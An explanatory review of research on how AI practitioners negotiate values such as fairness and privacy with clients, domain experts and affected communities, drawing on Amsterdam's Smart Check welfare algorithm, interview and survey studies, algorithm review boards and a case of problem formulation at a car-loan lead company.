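# How AI practitioners negotiate values with clients, domain experts and affected communities

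## What co-producing values means and how it has been studied

The people who build a machine-learning system have to decide what "fair", "safe" or "transparent" will require in that product. They seldom decide alone, because the organisation that ordered the system, the professionals whose field it enters, the staff who will operate it and the people whose lives it will change all have their own wishes. Since about 2019, researchers, many of them in human–computer interaction (the study of how people design and use computer systems), have studied how these groups reach a decision, mostly by interviewing the builders.

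### The case of Smart Check

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that would screen applications for welfare benefits and flag those worth investigating. The city had reason to be careful because a national algorithm for spotting childcare-benefit fraud had led to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in 2021. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper *Trouw* and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, Amsterdam did nearly everything that guidance on ethical AI recommends.

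"Fair" still needed a definition. An investigator can demand bank statements, summon an applicant or turn up at the door, so a wrong flag does harm even when the city pays the benefit in the end. There are several ways to count wrong flags. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account of the same investigation, gives four of them for the first version of the model:

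| Measure | How to compute it within a group | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | flagged ÷ everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone who did not warrant investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

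The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by every measure except the false discovery rate, by which it treated Dutch applicants worse. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data warranted investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants, based on the city's own labels, which it admitted were open to interpretation. As long as the groups differ in this way, no adjustment can make all four measures equal at once unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. The city therefore had to choose which measure to equalize, and it chose the false positive share so that each group would carry the same burden of needless investigations. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure had more to do with the efficiency of the predictions than with harm to vulnerable groups.

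The city also asked its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte for their opinions, and all three approved. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others who speak for them, opposed the plan. City staff first presented it to the council in autumn 2021 and held two more meetings. The council's comments led the team to cut the number of variables and to drop age. In March 2022, however, the council wrote that the experiment touched citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. It added that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications are fraudulent.

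The city carried on with the model, although the first version wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The team changed the weight of different cases in the training data to correct for this, and ran the new version on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. This version was instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It mostly led the city to investigate more people, with about the same chance of finding a real problem as before. In November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the pilot. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official Dutch entry on the system, lists it as out of use.

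The project team worked extensively on how to measure fairness, but the council's main question was whether a city should score welfare applicants this way at all. As an advisory committee, the council could not make the city act on its answer. Much of the research on values in AI concerns the same issue of which questions outsiders may answer and who decides that.

### Terms

Responsible AI covers the principles, roles and practices that are supposed to make AI systems fair, safe, private, transparent and accountable. The list of principles varies with whoever draws it up. Varanasi and Goyal (2023), in *It is currently hodgepodge*, contrast the values that large technology companies favour, such as fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy, with those in the agreement that 193 countries reached in November 2021 through UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and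 culture. There they find an emphasis on diversity, inclusion, harmony and non-maleficence, which means avoiding harm, and very little overlap. (This is a bit harsh, since UNESCO's text has a separate list of principles that does include fairness, privacy and transparency.)

Here, a value is something people hold that a system should respect or promote. A value is broader than any measure of it. For example, the false positive share is one attempt to measure the value of fairness, and people who agree about fairness can easily disagree about how to measure it.

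A practitioner is anyone who helps build or ship an AI system, including engineers, data scientists, designers, user researchers, product managers and policy staff. Their contact with people outside their organization varies widely. A user researcher may talk to customers every week, while an engineer on the same product may never meet one.

For "stakeholder", Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, go to an international engineering standard, which counts any individual or organisation with a right, share, claim or interest in a system. That includes people inside the company, such as its lawyers and managers. The kinds of stakeholder that matter most for negotiating values are these:

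- A client is the organisation or internal department that commissions a system or an analysis and can accept or refuse it.
- A domain expert has professional knowledge of the field the system is for, as a doctor or a teacher does.
- An end user operates the system or uses it directly.
- An affected community consists of people whose lives the system changes, whether or not they use it or pay for it.

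For Smart Check in Amsterdam, the welfare department was roughly the client, and fraud investigators supplied the domain knowledge. The end users would have been the municipal staff who handle applications. The applicants were the affected community, but they would never have used the system themselves. A team can therefore do thorough user research on a system like this and still miss the people with the most to lose from it.

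Stakeholder involvement means any activity in which practitioners ask stakeholders for information, judgements or decisions during development. The term covers both a half-hour test of whether the buttons make sense and a veto over the whole project, which is one reason a company's statement that it "involves stakeholders" carries little information on its own.

At the start of a project, problem formulation turns a client's general goal into a prediction target, data and a measure of success. Amsterdam wanted to check only the people who needed checking. To build a model for this, the team chose "investigation-worthy" as its target and some 3,400 past investigations as its data. Such choices involve values whether or not anyone mentions them. An outside adviser to the city pointed out that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group in the past, the model could learn those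 mistakes as facts about the group.

### Co-production and its sites

The idea of co-production comes from science and technology studies, a field that examines how science, technology and society shape one another. In *States of Knowledge* (2004), Sheila Jasanoff and her fellow contributors argue that what people know about the world and how they organize and govern it come into being together. For example, the label "investigation-worthy" is both a claim to know something about an applicant and an instruction about which office gets the file next.

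For values in AI, co-production means that a team's definition of fairness takes shape along with its job titles, review meetings and software, and each limits the others. Explaining why a product ended up with a particular version of "transparency" therefore requires looking at the organisation as well as the arguments.

Jasanoff's concept of co-production describes how values and technology come about. It doesn't imply that the process was good or that the participants were equal partners, though the word can suggest equality. When management picks a value and hands it to the engineers, that counts as co-production just as much as a community workshop does.

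Varanasi and Goyal, who brought the framework to responsible AI, look for co-production at three sites:

- Institutions are the structures that help or hinder people in working things out together. A compliance department is one, and so is an advisory council without a veto.
- Discourses are the kinds of talk through which people produce knowledge and tie it to practice. Colleagues who argue over whether "equity" is a matter of skin tone are engaged in one, and the dispute over whether a 3% fraud rate justifies an algorithm was another.
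- Representations are the things people make to carry that knowledge, from slides and user stories to the finished product itself.

Jasanoff's book has a fourth item, identities, which Varanasi and Goyal leave out. This is something of a loss for studies of AI, because a project also determines who counts as an expert, a user or a suspect. The Participation Council's members saw themselves as defending citizens' rights, while the project's manager saw them as too emotional about the benefits system. Their dispute is hard to understand without considering these identities.

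The framework classifies evidence but makes no predictions, so it can't be tested like a hypothesis. The boundaries between its categories are also somewhat unclear. Varanasi and Goyal place the difficulties that practitioners described under institutions and discourses, and the remedies under representations, even when the remedy is a meeting rather than a representation.

They call those remedies value levers, a term from earlier research on values in technology design. Helen Nissenbaum and colleagues had argued that technology is not neutral because designers build values into it through their choices. Batya Friedman and colleagues built on this idea to develop value-sensitive design, a method for working out which values are at stake and what they mean, studying the people concerned, and examining what the technology makes easy or hard. Critics found it awkward to use in companies, where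 it seemed slow and often required specialists. In response, Katie Shilton proposed the value lever, an activity that prompts a team to discuss values during ordinary work. Even a bias test, which may not look like ethics work, can be a lever because someone must first choose which groups to compare and which errors to count. Earlier research had studied levers in a narrow range of settings, such as among designers. Varanasi and Goyal looked for them across many roles and describe ten.

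### Three studies of practice

Varanasi and Goyal interviewed 23 practitioners from 10 organisations between April and June 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT. The interviews lasted 65 minutes on average. A recruitment agency found the participants, using quotas for gender, role, company size, sector and involvement in responsible AI activities. The group included five engineers, five product or programme managers and five people in policy and governance, along with designers, user researchers, directors and support staff. Fifteen worked for large companies. Seven worked for service companies, the kind most likely to build for an outside client, so the study's evidence about clients comes from a minority of its interviews. All but one participant worked for an organisation based in the United States, though five lived in the Global South.

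The interviewers used a ready-made list of values to get people talking, and asked for actual episodes, such as a conflict with a colleague or a time when the participant resisted someone else's values. The researchers then grouped the answers into themes and arranged them by Jasanoff's sites.

Kallina and colleagues compared what official guidance recommends with what companies do. They first read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, Amnesty International and the White House, to find out what benefits these organisations expect from involving stakeholders. They excluded guidance written by companies to keep the comparison clear. They then ran an online survey, which 149 people started. After excluding 17 who did not finish and two who answered implausibly fast, they had 130 respondents, 99 of them recruited through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take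 part in research. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers selected for related skills, such as coding and interface design, and added screening questions. Finally, they interviewed ten respondents who had left an email address, for about an hour each.

The sample was young, and 84% of respondents lived in Europe, 82% were men, and 78% had worked on AI systems for three years or less. About a third described a system for a customer organisation's internal use, which makes the survey more useful on clients than its title suggests. The paper does not say when the survey ran, but a reference to Prolific's website from June 2023 suggests it was around then.

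The widest view comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies published up to August 2025. The researchers started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. The oldest paper dates from 2019, and 107 of the 161 appeared in 2023 or later. Studies had to gather evidence from people in industry who work on AI, so a study of Smart Check, a public project, would not have qualified unless the researchers had also spoken to someone in industry.

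Five of the review's nine authors were at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. The 2022 interview study had two authors, one of whom worked at Google. Insiders get access that others do not, and they know what to ask. They also have a professional stake in how company practice is portrayed, although neither paper is flattering about it.

### What interviews can and cannot show

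Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Two used controlled experiments, and three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work and asks them questions as they go.

In interviews, practitioners can explain reasons and sequences of events that log files don't record, such as why a team dropped a safety proposal, who objected and what happened the week after. One believable account is enough to establish that something happens in companies, but not how often. When Varanasi and Goyal write that three participants described a problem, they are counting the people who brought it up. The other twenty may have had the same problem without mentioning it. The interview questions also asked about difficulties and conflicts, so we should expect many of them in the answers.

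Because there are so few experiments, the evidence about effects is even weaker. When a study reports that a workshop or a checklist helped, it usually means that participants thought it did. Hardly any of this research measured whether the product then treated anyone better.

People also tend to describe what they ought to do rather than what they actually do. Kallina and colleagues tried to avoid this by tying most of their survey questions to one specific system the respondent had worked on. They had in mind earlier interviews by Groves and colleagues, in which practitioners knew the best practices for involving the public but could rarely name an occasion when their own company had followed them.

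The choice of participants biases the results in partly predictable ways. Varanasi and Goyal recruited people already active in responsible AI. Kallina and colleagues advertised a study on stakeholder involvement, which probably put off people with no interest in it, and they argue that a less interested sample would have shown even weaker practice. That seems right for the amount of involvement, so their figures are best read as an upper limit. The argument does not apply to conflict, because people who care about a value will notice when the company overrides it and may well report more clashes than their colleagues would.

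A more serious gap is that most studies of these negotiations include only one party's account. This follows from how researchers have defined the field, since a review of practitioners' experience will collect what practitioners say. Smart Check is an example of what such studies can miss. The project's manager told reporters that the Participation Council was never going to support the idea, because there was too much emotion in the group and its members feared another scandal. A researcher who had interviewed only the project team might have recorded this as "stakeholder resistance", but the council's letter contains an argument about rights and proportionality. The reporters could compare the two accounts because they had spoken to both parties and also had the model and its test results.

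Two recent studies include a wider range of participants, but neither is large enough to correct the imbalance in who has been studied. For *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025), researchers interviewed ten AI developers and seven domain experts in June and July 2025. The experts worked closely with field staff and end users, but the researchers did not interview either of those groups. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) draws on interviews with twelve researchers, developers, activists and data workers, so each group had only a few participants. The research team recruited partly through advocacy mailing lists and forums for moderators, where politically engaged people are easy to find.

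Most of the evidence is also Western. Deng and colleagues counted nine papers with participants from Asia. They give two inconsistent counts of papers with American participants, but the United States and Europe dominate on either count. In the studies they reviewed, European practitioners often traced their awareness of responsible AI to European Union law, especially on data protection, while many American and British practitioners traced theirs to company policy and public debate. Findings about how teams come to care about privacy may therefore partly reflect where those teams work.

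Some of the evidence may also be out of date. Deng and colleagues report that dedicated roles and routine procedures for responsible AI have become more common in studies published since 2023, so an account from early 2022 may describe arrangements that a company has since replaced. The evidence for this trend comes largely from comparing different people at different companies. As an exception, they cite Vaast, who interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and the same 26 again in 2023. The practitioners felt that the field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Repeat interviews are stronger evidence of change than two unrelated samples, though these still record only what people perceived.

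The evidence is thinnest for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. Most of the 161 studies concern older predictive systems, where a team usually knows what the model is for and can list the people it will affect. A team working on a general-purpose model may be unable to do either, and Deng and colleagues consider it unclear whether existing findings about documentation, expertise and accountability still apply. In particular, they call for research on frontier laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models.

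Newer work has begun to study recent systems on a small scale. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) draws on half-hour interviews with eleven people who develop, market or sell agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The interviewers gave everyone the same three invented manufacturing scenarios, written so that values would conflict, and asked what should happen and why. This makes the answers easier to compare than those from open interviews about people's own jobs. But the scenarios involved no real clients, and the participants had nothing at stake in their answers.

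## Who raises values inside the company, and with what authority

Someone has to raise fairness as an issue before a team can argue over what it requires. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council could object to Smart Check but could not stop it. Many people who raise such objections inside companies, including some whose job is to raise them, are in a similar position.

### Volunteers and reluctant teachers

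In the companies that Varanasi and Goyal studied in spring 2022, either colleagues who cared about values raised them from below, or management introduced them from above. Eight of the 23 practitioners had started or experienced efforts from below. They included a user researcher, a designer, a content designer and a programme manager, so most of them were not the people who make the technical decisions. The programme manager spoke of "responsible innovation vigilantes", employees in scattered teams who say they want to look after certain values and ask to make that their job.

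The volunteers could pick values that suited their own product, and they often started early enough to prevent harm. Volunteering also let people without engineering authority take the lead. But the work took time from their ordinary jobs, and they had to persuade their teams one conversation at a time.

Other people became their team's expert because nobody else would take the role. A product manager at an energy company had been reading about responsible AI out of curiosity, though colleagues thought it unimportant. When a future compliance requirement emerged, nobody wanted the extra work, so it went to the product manager, the only one who had read about the subject. A technical manager elsewhere became "the face of privacy" and had to teach colleagues and outside partners how to handle data. These people also had to work out for themselves, for example, what trustworthiness should mean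 for a model that follows fixed rules.

The work was hard to plan because it could come up at any time. One user researcher's team had added explanations to a product to make it more transparent, then learned from user feedback that too many explanations led people to trust it more than they should. The researcher had to tell the team and suggest improvements. Five participants described how such responsibilities burdened their working lives. Colleagues tended to see the work as administrative, and employers did not always recognise it as part of building AI. Two people gave up the work because they could not keep doing it alongside their own jobs.

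An earlier study, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020), found much the same in interviews with 26 practitioners from 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven were volunteering time outside their official job, and 14 worked alone. Volunteers had trouble explaining the work in their performance reviews. In several cases the company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had shown the need for one by investigating possible bias in models that were about to go into use.

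Most of these organisations acted only under outside pressure, and employees learned to use that pressure. Some asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found out about a problem. One collected screenshots of bad results and sent them to influential colleagues. Both studies recruited people already involved in responsible AI, so they can't show what share of companies depend on volunteers, but their findings on what happens to the volunteers are very similar.

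The people teaching their colleagues are often still learning. In *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners and 24 people who had produced training for practitioners. At least some of the interviews took place in late 2022 or later. Most interviewees had learned about responsible AI at work, and many had taught themselves from internal web pages, research papers and social media. Searching for material took some inside knowledge, and one trainer doubted that a newcomer would know to look for "responsible AI" at a company that had earlier talked about "fairness" and "human-centered" machine learning.

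The courses mostly covered how to calculate fairness measures, use software tools and follow the company's review process. Practitioners also wanted help with disagreements. One did not know how to start a conversation about responsible AI with colleagues, and trainers struggled to teach people how to take a concern to their manager. This gap matters because someone who can measure a difference between two groups may still not know how to persuade the person who controls the schedule. Trainers thought small discussion groups worked best for teaching these skills, but their employers wanted short courses that many staff could take alone. Some companies later reorganised the teams that made the courses or laid off their members.

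### Values chosen by management

When management chooses the values, employees don't have to campaign for them, but they may also have no say in the choice. An engineer who worked on conversational models told Varanasi and Goyal that such discussions probably happened "above my pay grade". By the time the project reached the engineer, someone had cleared the ethics and fixed the list of values to implement. At another company, where trust was central to the business, a research director had to concentrate on biases that might reduce users' trust. Such teams get resources and support across the organisation, but the people who know the product best may never ask whether these are the right values for it.

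Privacy benefits most from this arrangement. Eighteen of the 23 participants said they were comfortable discussing established values such as privacy and security, which they contrasted with explainability and robustness. Privacy had the support of compliance departments and specialists. Rakova and colleagues cite research by Bamberger and Mulligan that helps to explain how it got this support. Legislation put companies under pressure but was vague enough that they had to rely on the judgement of their own privacy professionals, who gained autonomy and power as a result. In 2022 there was nothing comparable for non-maleficence or even for safety, which Varanasi and Goyal count among the less clearly defined values.

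Five of the companies with top-down structures took up such lesser-known values without any central procedure. Others set up advisory teams, but product teams had trouble finding them. A manager who ran one of these programmes said that internal web pages pointed to many different places and that there was no single contact. The manager called the situation "currently hodgepodge", which gave the paper its title. Some product teams came with a list of possible harms and wanted feedback. Others came because someone had told them to, and had barely thought about the subject. Others knew only that they were using machine learning and were supposed to find someone.

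Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found the same problem among product managers. They wrote to ten they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. The sample is tiny and made up of acquaintances, but product managers are the people who would need to call on such a team. A director at another large company had heard of its fairness team but saw no need to consult it. He said ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, but academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the business for racial bias in its algorithms.

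### What an official role changes

Some companies had by then made ethics a formal responsibility. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, call the people who hold it "ethics owners". They explain that in corporate language, owning a project means being responsible for it, often across several divisions or levels of the hierarchy. Varanasi and Goyal think ethics owners are better off than the volunteers they interviewed, because ethics owners have defined duties and visible work that can advance their careers. They are comparing their interviews with someone else's paper, but the difference in recognition is plausible.

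Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people around 2022, most of them current or former members of responsible AI initiatives at technology companies. Although most had an official role, they still had to get things done by persuasion, so Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs". Product teams were mostly friendly and said they wanted to help, but the ethics staff could seldom require a change before launch, and few of their companies had made an early ethics review compulsory.

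Product managers controlled the time and much of the money. If a dataset needed new labels or a model needed a fairness evaluation, the ethics worker might have to ask the product team to pay for it from the project's budget. Teams often asked for advice only after training the model, when changes were expensive and launch was close. The advice then caused a delay, which made ethics staff look like an obstacle. Participants reported much better experiences when they joined a project at the idea stage.

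Company targets made the job harder. Teams worked towards figures such as revenue or monthly users, and some assumed that any fairness measure would make their model less accurate. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving the product alone would lose more money than slowing it down. He never saw any while he was there, and without it the company carried on as before. Engineers wanted to know whether they had to score 80% or 85% on a fairness test, but there was no clear answer in law or research.

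Metcalf and colleagues had warned that companies might absorb ethics into the industry's older commitments, including technological solutionism (the belief that technology can fix social problems) and market fundamentalism. The request for a pass mark looks like an example of solutionism, and the demand for proof of lost revenue is certainly an example of market fundamentalism.

The same intern had three bosses in three months because of frequent reorganisations. This is annoying for anyone, but it is worse for people who have no formal power and depend on knowing whom to talk to, because with each reorganisation they could lose allies they had spent months finding.

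Some practitioners adapted by changing their vocabulary. One researcher rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product, which everyone could support. This approach probably works well for a speech recogniser that fails on some accents. It is less useful when a feature shouldn't use AI at all, a situation several participants had faced.

Speaking up could also be risky. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to discover a serious problem just before or after a launch and have to act as a whistleblower without protection. Participants from marginalised groups often felt a stronger duty to speak and met more hostility when they did. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google had made headlines. *Challenges for Responsible AI Practitioners and the Importance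 of Solidarity*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, notes that Google later also fired Margaret Mitchell, a leader of its Ethical AI team.

A few of the people in Rakova and colleagues' study described stress from the work, and some had left their organisations by October 2020, less than a year after the interviews. The paper does not give their reasons, so the departures prove little. It is also hard to know how typical Ali and colleagues' participants were. The researchers contacted over 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The sample may underrepresent both people who were content, who may have had less reason to talk, and people with the most to tell, who may have been unable to.

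### More jobs and procedures since 2023

A small minority of Ali and colleagues' participants described a more orderly process, in which every project began with an impact assessment and a committee had to approve sensitive uses. In the literature that Deng and colleagues reviewed, studies from 2023 onwards describe more of this formal structure, with engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts whose job descriptions include responsible AI. Companies have also turned voluntary guidelines into compulsory checklists and internal audits.

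The change is clearest in fairness testing, which checks whether a system produces systematically different results for different social groups. In the earlier studies, many practitioners had never tested for fairness, and some developers had discovered biases by accident. In the later studies, many practitioners had established procedures, and some teams looked for possible bias while still deciding what the model should predict. Documentation has also changed. Good records of how a model performs now count towards some practitioners' performance targets, a kind of credit that the volunteers of 2019 and 2022 lacked.

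Attitudes also changed, judging by Vaast's repeat interviews, in which even people with little experience of responsible AI noticed the shift. But Deng and colleagues also cite Vaast's study as evidence that practitioners worry about procedures turning into box-ticking and lack the resources to meet their own standards.

The most common complaint is still that companies put other AI development ahead of responsible AI. More than 120 of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed report this. Only 54 of the papers appeared before 2023, so even if all of those report it, at least 67 of the 107 later papers must too. Some of the later papers, such as Varanasi and Goyal's, rely on older interviews, so the figure may lag behind current practice by a year or two.

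Deng and colleagues describe responsible AI teams as severely understaffed, with too few designers, user researchers and policy specialists. Engineers who could test for fairness go to model development first. The remaining staff take on work beyond their formal roles, which many papers name as a major cause of burnout. Start-ups have the hardest time because they are trying to survive. Studies from 2024 and 2025 report that new dedicated roles have helped somewhat, but that responsible AI still has far fewer staff than the rest of AI development.

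This evidence can't show whether these teams have grown overall, because it doesn't include headcounts from the same companies over several years. New job titles also don't guarantee that a team will last. Several large technology companies have announced responsible AI teams and later dismantled them.

Responsible AI policies have spread faster than the power to enforce them. In Bughin's 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, respondents broadly agreed that their companies had such policies. Yet *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster's 2025 synthesis of the literature, cites Bughin's conclusion that few companies have fully put their principles into practice, and lists "power to act" among four common barriers.

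### Middle-out structures and review boards

Varanasi and Goyal propose combining the two routes in a "middle-out" approach. A company would make the working methods that volunteers had developed standard for every team. An independent group would guide product teams while leaving them room to choose values that fit their product. Data workers, internal model testers and others who are usually left out of these discussions could join them, and outside communities and experts would take part from an early stage.

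This would relieve the volunteers and might prevent some mismatches between central values and particular products. But Varanasi and Goyal did not see it in use at any of the ten organisations, and they leave finding or simulating examples to future research. They also say little about what happens when the independent group and a product manager disagree. Ali and colleagues' participants were already offering guidance, and product teams could ignore it.

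Participants in a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine-learning conference recommended veto power at many levels, from individual employees with whistleblower protection to internal committees, investors and board members. In Partnership on AI's summary, the essential feature is that nobody can overrule a decision to stop.

The nearest thing in existing practice is an algorithm review board, a committee that examines models before or during their use. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science between July and September 2023. Eight had such a board at their organisation, usually under another name:

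| Sector | What the board reviews | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Models, according to risk | Not the board |
| Technology | Documentation | Not the board |
| Health | Everything | The board, by majority vote |
| Health | Documentation | The board, by unanimous vote |
| Health | Everything | The board's co-chairs |
| Health | Whatever developers submit | Not the board |
| Finance (two boards) | Everything, in more depth where risk is higher | The board, by consensus |

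Deng and colleagues, citing Hadley and colleagues' study among others, call such boards relatively rare and say they often lack clear authority. That is somewhat pessimistic, since nearly half the study's participants had a board and five of the eight boards could stop a model. But Hadley and colleagues found some of their participants at a conference on fairness in computing, so boards are probably more common in their sample than in organisations generally.

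All four participants in health had a board, as did both who worked for finance companies. Only one of the five in technology did, and that board had no power to decide. Health and finance organisations were already used to regulators and formal risk reviews, and ten of the 17 participants named integration with existing governance as important for success. A bank's model-risk officers can refuse a model because that is already part of their job, but a technology company that copies the committee will not automatically adopt the practice of refusing models.

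It would also have to accept the delay. At one finance company, low-risk models could get approval almost immediately, while complicated ones took between two weeks and a month. At a health organisation, the whole process could take more than a year for systems used with electronic health records. Thirteen of the 17 participants mentioned tension between responsible AI and profit, and seven said people saw governance as a cost because it slowed development.

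Boards do not always solve the problem of unpaid work either, since five of the eight relied on volunteers. Two participants had more volunteers than they needed, but another struggled to get reviews on time because the reviewers' main jobs came first. Giving one executive the decision is faster, and four participants had someone in that role. They and others worried that one person would have too much work, too narrow a range of knowledge and possibly a conflict of interest.

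Nobody in the study could say what would count as success. Organisations counted reviews, approvals and registered tools, and one finance board took the absence of public failures as a good sign. These figures can show that a board is busy, but not whether the systems it approved treated people better. Most board members were the organisations' own specialists, such as privacy officers, clinicians and risk managers. None of the eight descriptions mentions end users or people from an affected community. The government board included representatives of non-profit organisations, but it met only four times a year and could not stop a model.

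## Agreeing with a client on what the system is for

By the time a review board judges a model, the team and the client have usually agreed on what it should predict, which data it will use, and what will count as success. These choices can make a system unfair before anyone runs a fairness test.

### Six stages of work with a client

Most research on data science begins when the data arrive. Kross and Guo (2021), in *Orienting, Framing, Bridging, Magic, and Counseling*, began earlier, with how a data scientist finds a client. They interviewed ten data scientists in North America, each with at least five years' experience. Half worked in academia and half in companies, government or freelance work. Kross and Guo used these accounts to put together a six-stage workflow.

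Reaching agreement starts with the data scientist earning the client's trust. Seven of the ten described building up social capital by being right on earlier projects, then using some of it up when they told a client that something couldn't be done. A newcomer is therefore in a weak position to refuse a request, and even a veteran can refuse only so often.

Next comes orienting. Data scientists often felt they were "parachuting in" to a project whose limits other people had already set. They joined at one of five points:

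- at the very start, when they could help to choose the question and the data
- after the client had chosen a technique, such as deep learning for medical images
- after the client had collected the data
- when the client wanted one particular number
- after the client had tried the analysis and failed

The later choices leave less of the goal undecided, but the practitioner and client usually still have something to discuss. One client insisted on a hospital readmission rate without knowing what data it required, and the data scientist had to ask what counted as a readmission.

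Data scientists can best question the goal during problem framing, when they try to find out what the client really needs. All ten did this before starting the analysis. One looked for the "question under the question". Another asked clients what they would use the results for and how far ahead a prediction had to reach, and had them describe the tables they hoped to publish. A freelance consultant took care to explain that these questions weren't a criticism of the client's work.

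At the same time, the data scientist explains what the methods can do, and the client explains the field. This can change the question too. The client may then ask for something more realistic, and the data scientist may notice that an important variable is missing.

Half of the participants said, without prompting, that clients regarded the technical work that follows as "magic". One had spent two weeks cleaning free-text data while her business colleagues had no idea what she was doing. Kross and Guo are mainly concerned that clients underestimate how long such work takes. But the work also affects values, because a decision about which records to leave out can change whom the results describe, and the client will probably never hear about the decision.

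In the last stage, counselling, the data scientist presents the results and helps the client accept them. One client, who was excited about the biology, learned that the finished experiment had a flawed design. The data scientist said the client went through all the stages of grief in an hour. The data scientist and client may then return to problem framing and reconsider the goal, but by this time the client has spent money and may have promised results to other people.

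A data scientist can thus question the goal before taking the job, during problem framing and again when discussing results, but may not dare to. The clients were often executives, or professors whose grants paid the data scientists' salaries. A senior manager who is sure that one version of a web page sells more may only want numbers that prove it. One participant said that clients want the data scientist to push back, but that a large difference in power makes this very hard. In organisations with many data scientists, some feared that a client who disliked the results would replace them. A few expressed disagreement with a client's choice of technique more mildly, by offering a simpler method first.

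Seven participants mentioned, again without prompting, that their formal education had taught them little or nothing about this part of the job. A go-between can help. Kross and Guo cite Hou and Wang's study of two hackathons (short events at which volunteers work on data problems), where students acting as brokers helped data scientists and non-profit organisations work better together. Few commercial projects have anyone in that role.

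Kross and Guo relied on the data scientists' own accounts and did not interview their clients. An earlier study they discuss, by Mao and colleagues, included six biomedical scientists alongside 16 data scientists and also found tension over how to define the problem. The participants in Kross and Guo's 2021 study were analysts who inform decisions, rather than engineers who build predictive models. The interviews took place before ChatGPT was released, so they don't cover clients who arrive with an analysis written by a chatbot. The participants mostly described objecting to goals that were vague or unrealistic, but a goal can be unfair even if it is clear and achievable.

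### How a good lead became a credit score

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) traced how the goal of one project changed. One of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company from June to November 2017, and collected more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes. The project was for a subsidiary they call CarCorp.

CarCorp gathered details of people who needed a car loan but had poor credit or little credit history, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. CarCorp's business team was the data scientists' client. The dealers were CarCorp's customers, and the would-be borrowers were the affected community.

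The project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Some colleagues thought a lead's quality depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and decided to judge leads by whether the dealer could finance the person's purchase. Since dealers had different rules for approving loans, the task became to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve one.

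The data scientists needed to know whom each dealer had approved to do this. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers reported their decisions because they had little to gain from it. The data scientists advised CarCorp to invest in collecting this information. In the meantime, both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they had.

They chose credit scores, which mattered a great deal in dealers' decisions. CarCorp could not obtain exact scores because American law required each person's consent, and people had no reason to give it to a company that didn't lend money. Partner firms had supplied approximate ranges for about 10% of the leads. Adding these made it easier to predict who could get finance, so the team set out to predict the ranges for the other 90%.

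The partners' credit score ranges did not line up. One partner might use 476–525 where another used 451–500 and 501–550. Market research and word of mouth both suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the project became about predicting whether someone's score was above 500. This left only two categories, which spared the data scientist most of the work of reconciling the ranges.

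It failed anyway because many people were in the 476–525 range, on both sides of the cut-off, and the best models did only slightly better than a coin toss at separating them. Free tax data by zip code did not help. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian but decided against it because they couldn't tell whether it would be useful without buying it first. The project stopped two months later.

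Each change had a sensible practical reason, and the stated goal was still to improve lead quality, but the consequences for borrowers had changed considerably. Under the matching plan, almost everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer, but the system would have copied the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices. With the cut-off, people below 500 might never have reached a dealer, even if some dealers had financed people like them before. However, dealers would have received some people they didn't usually consider.

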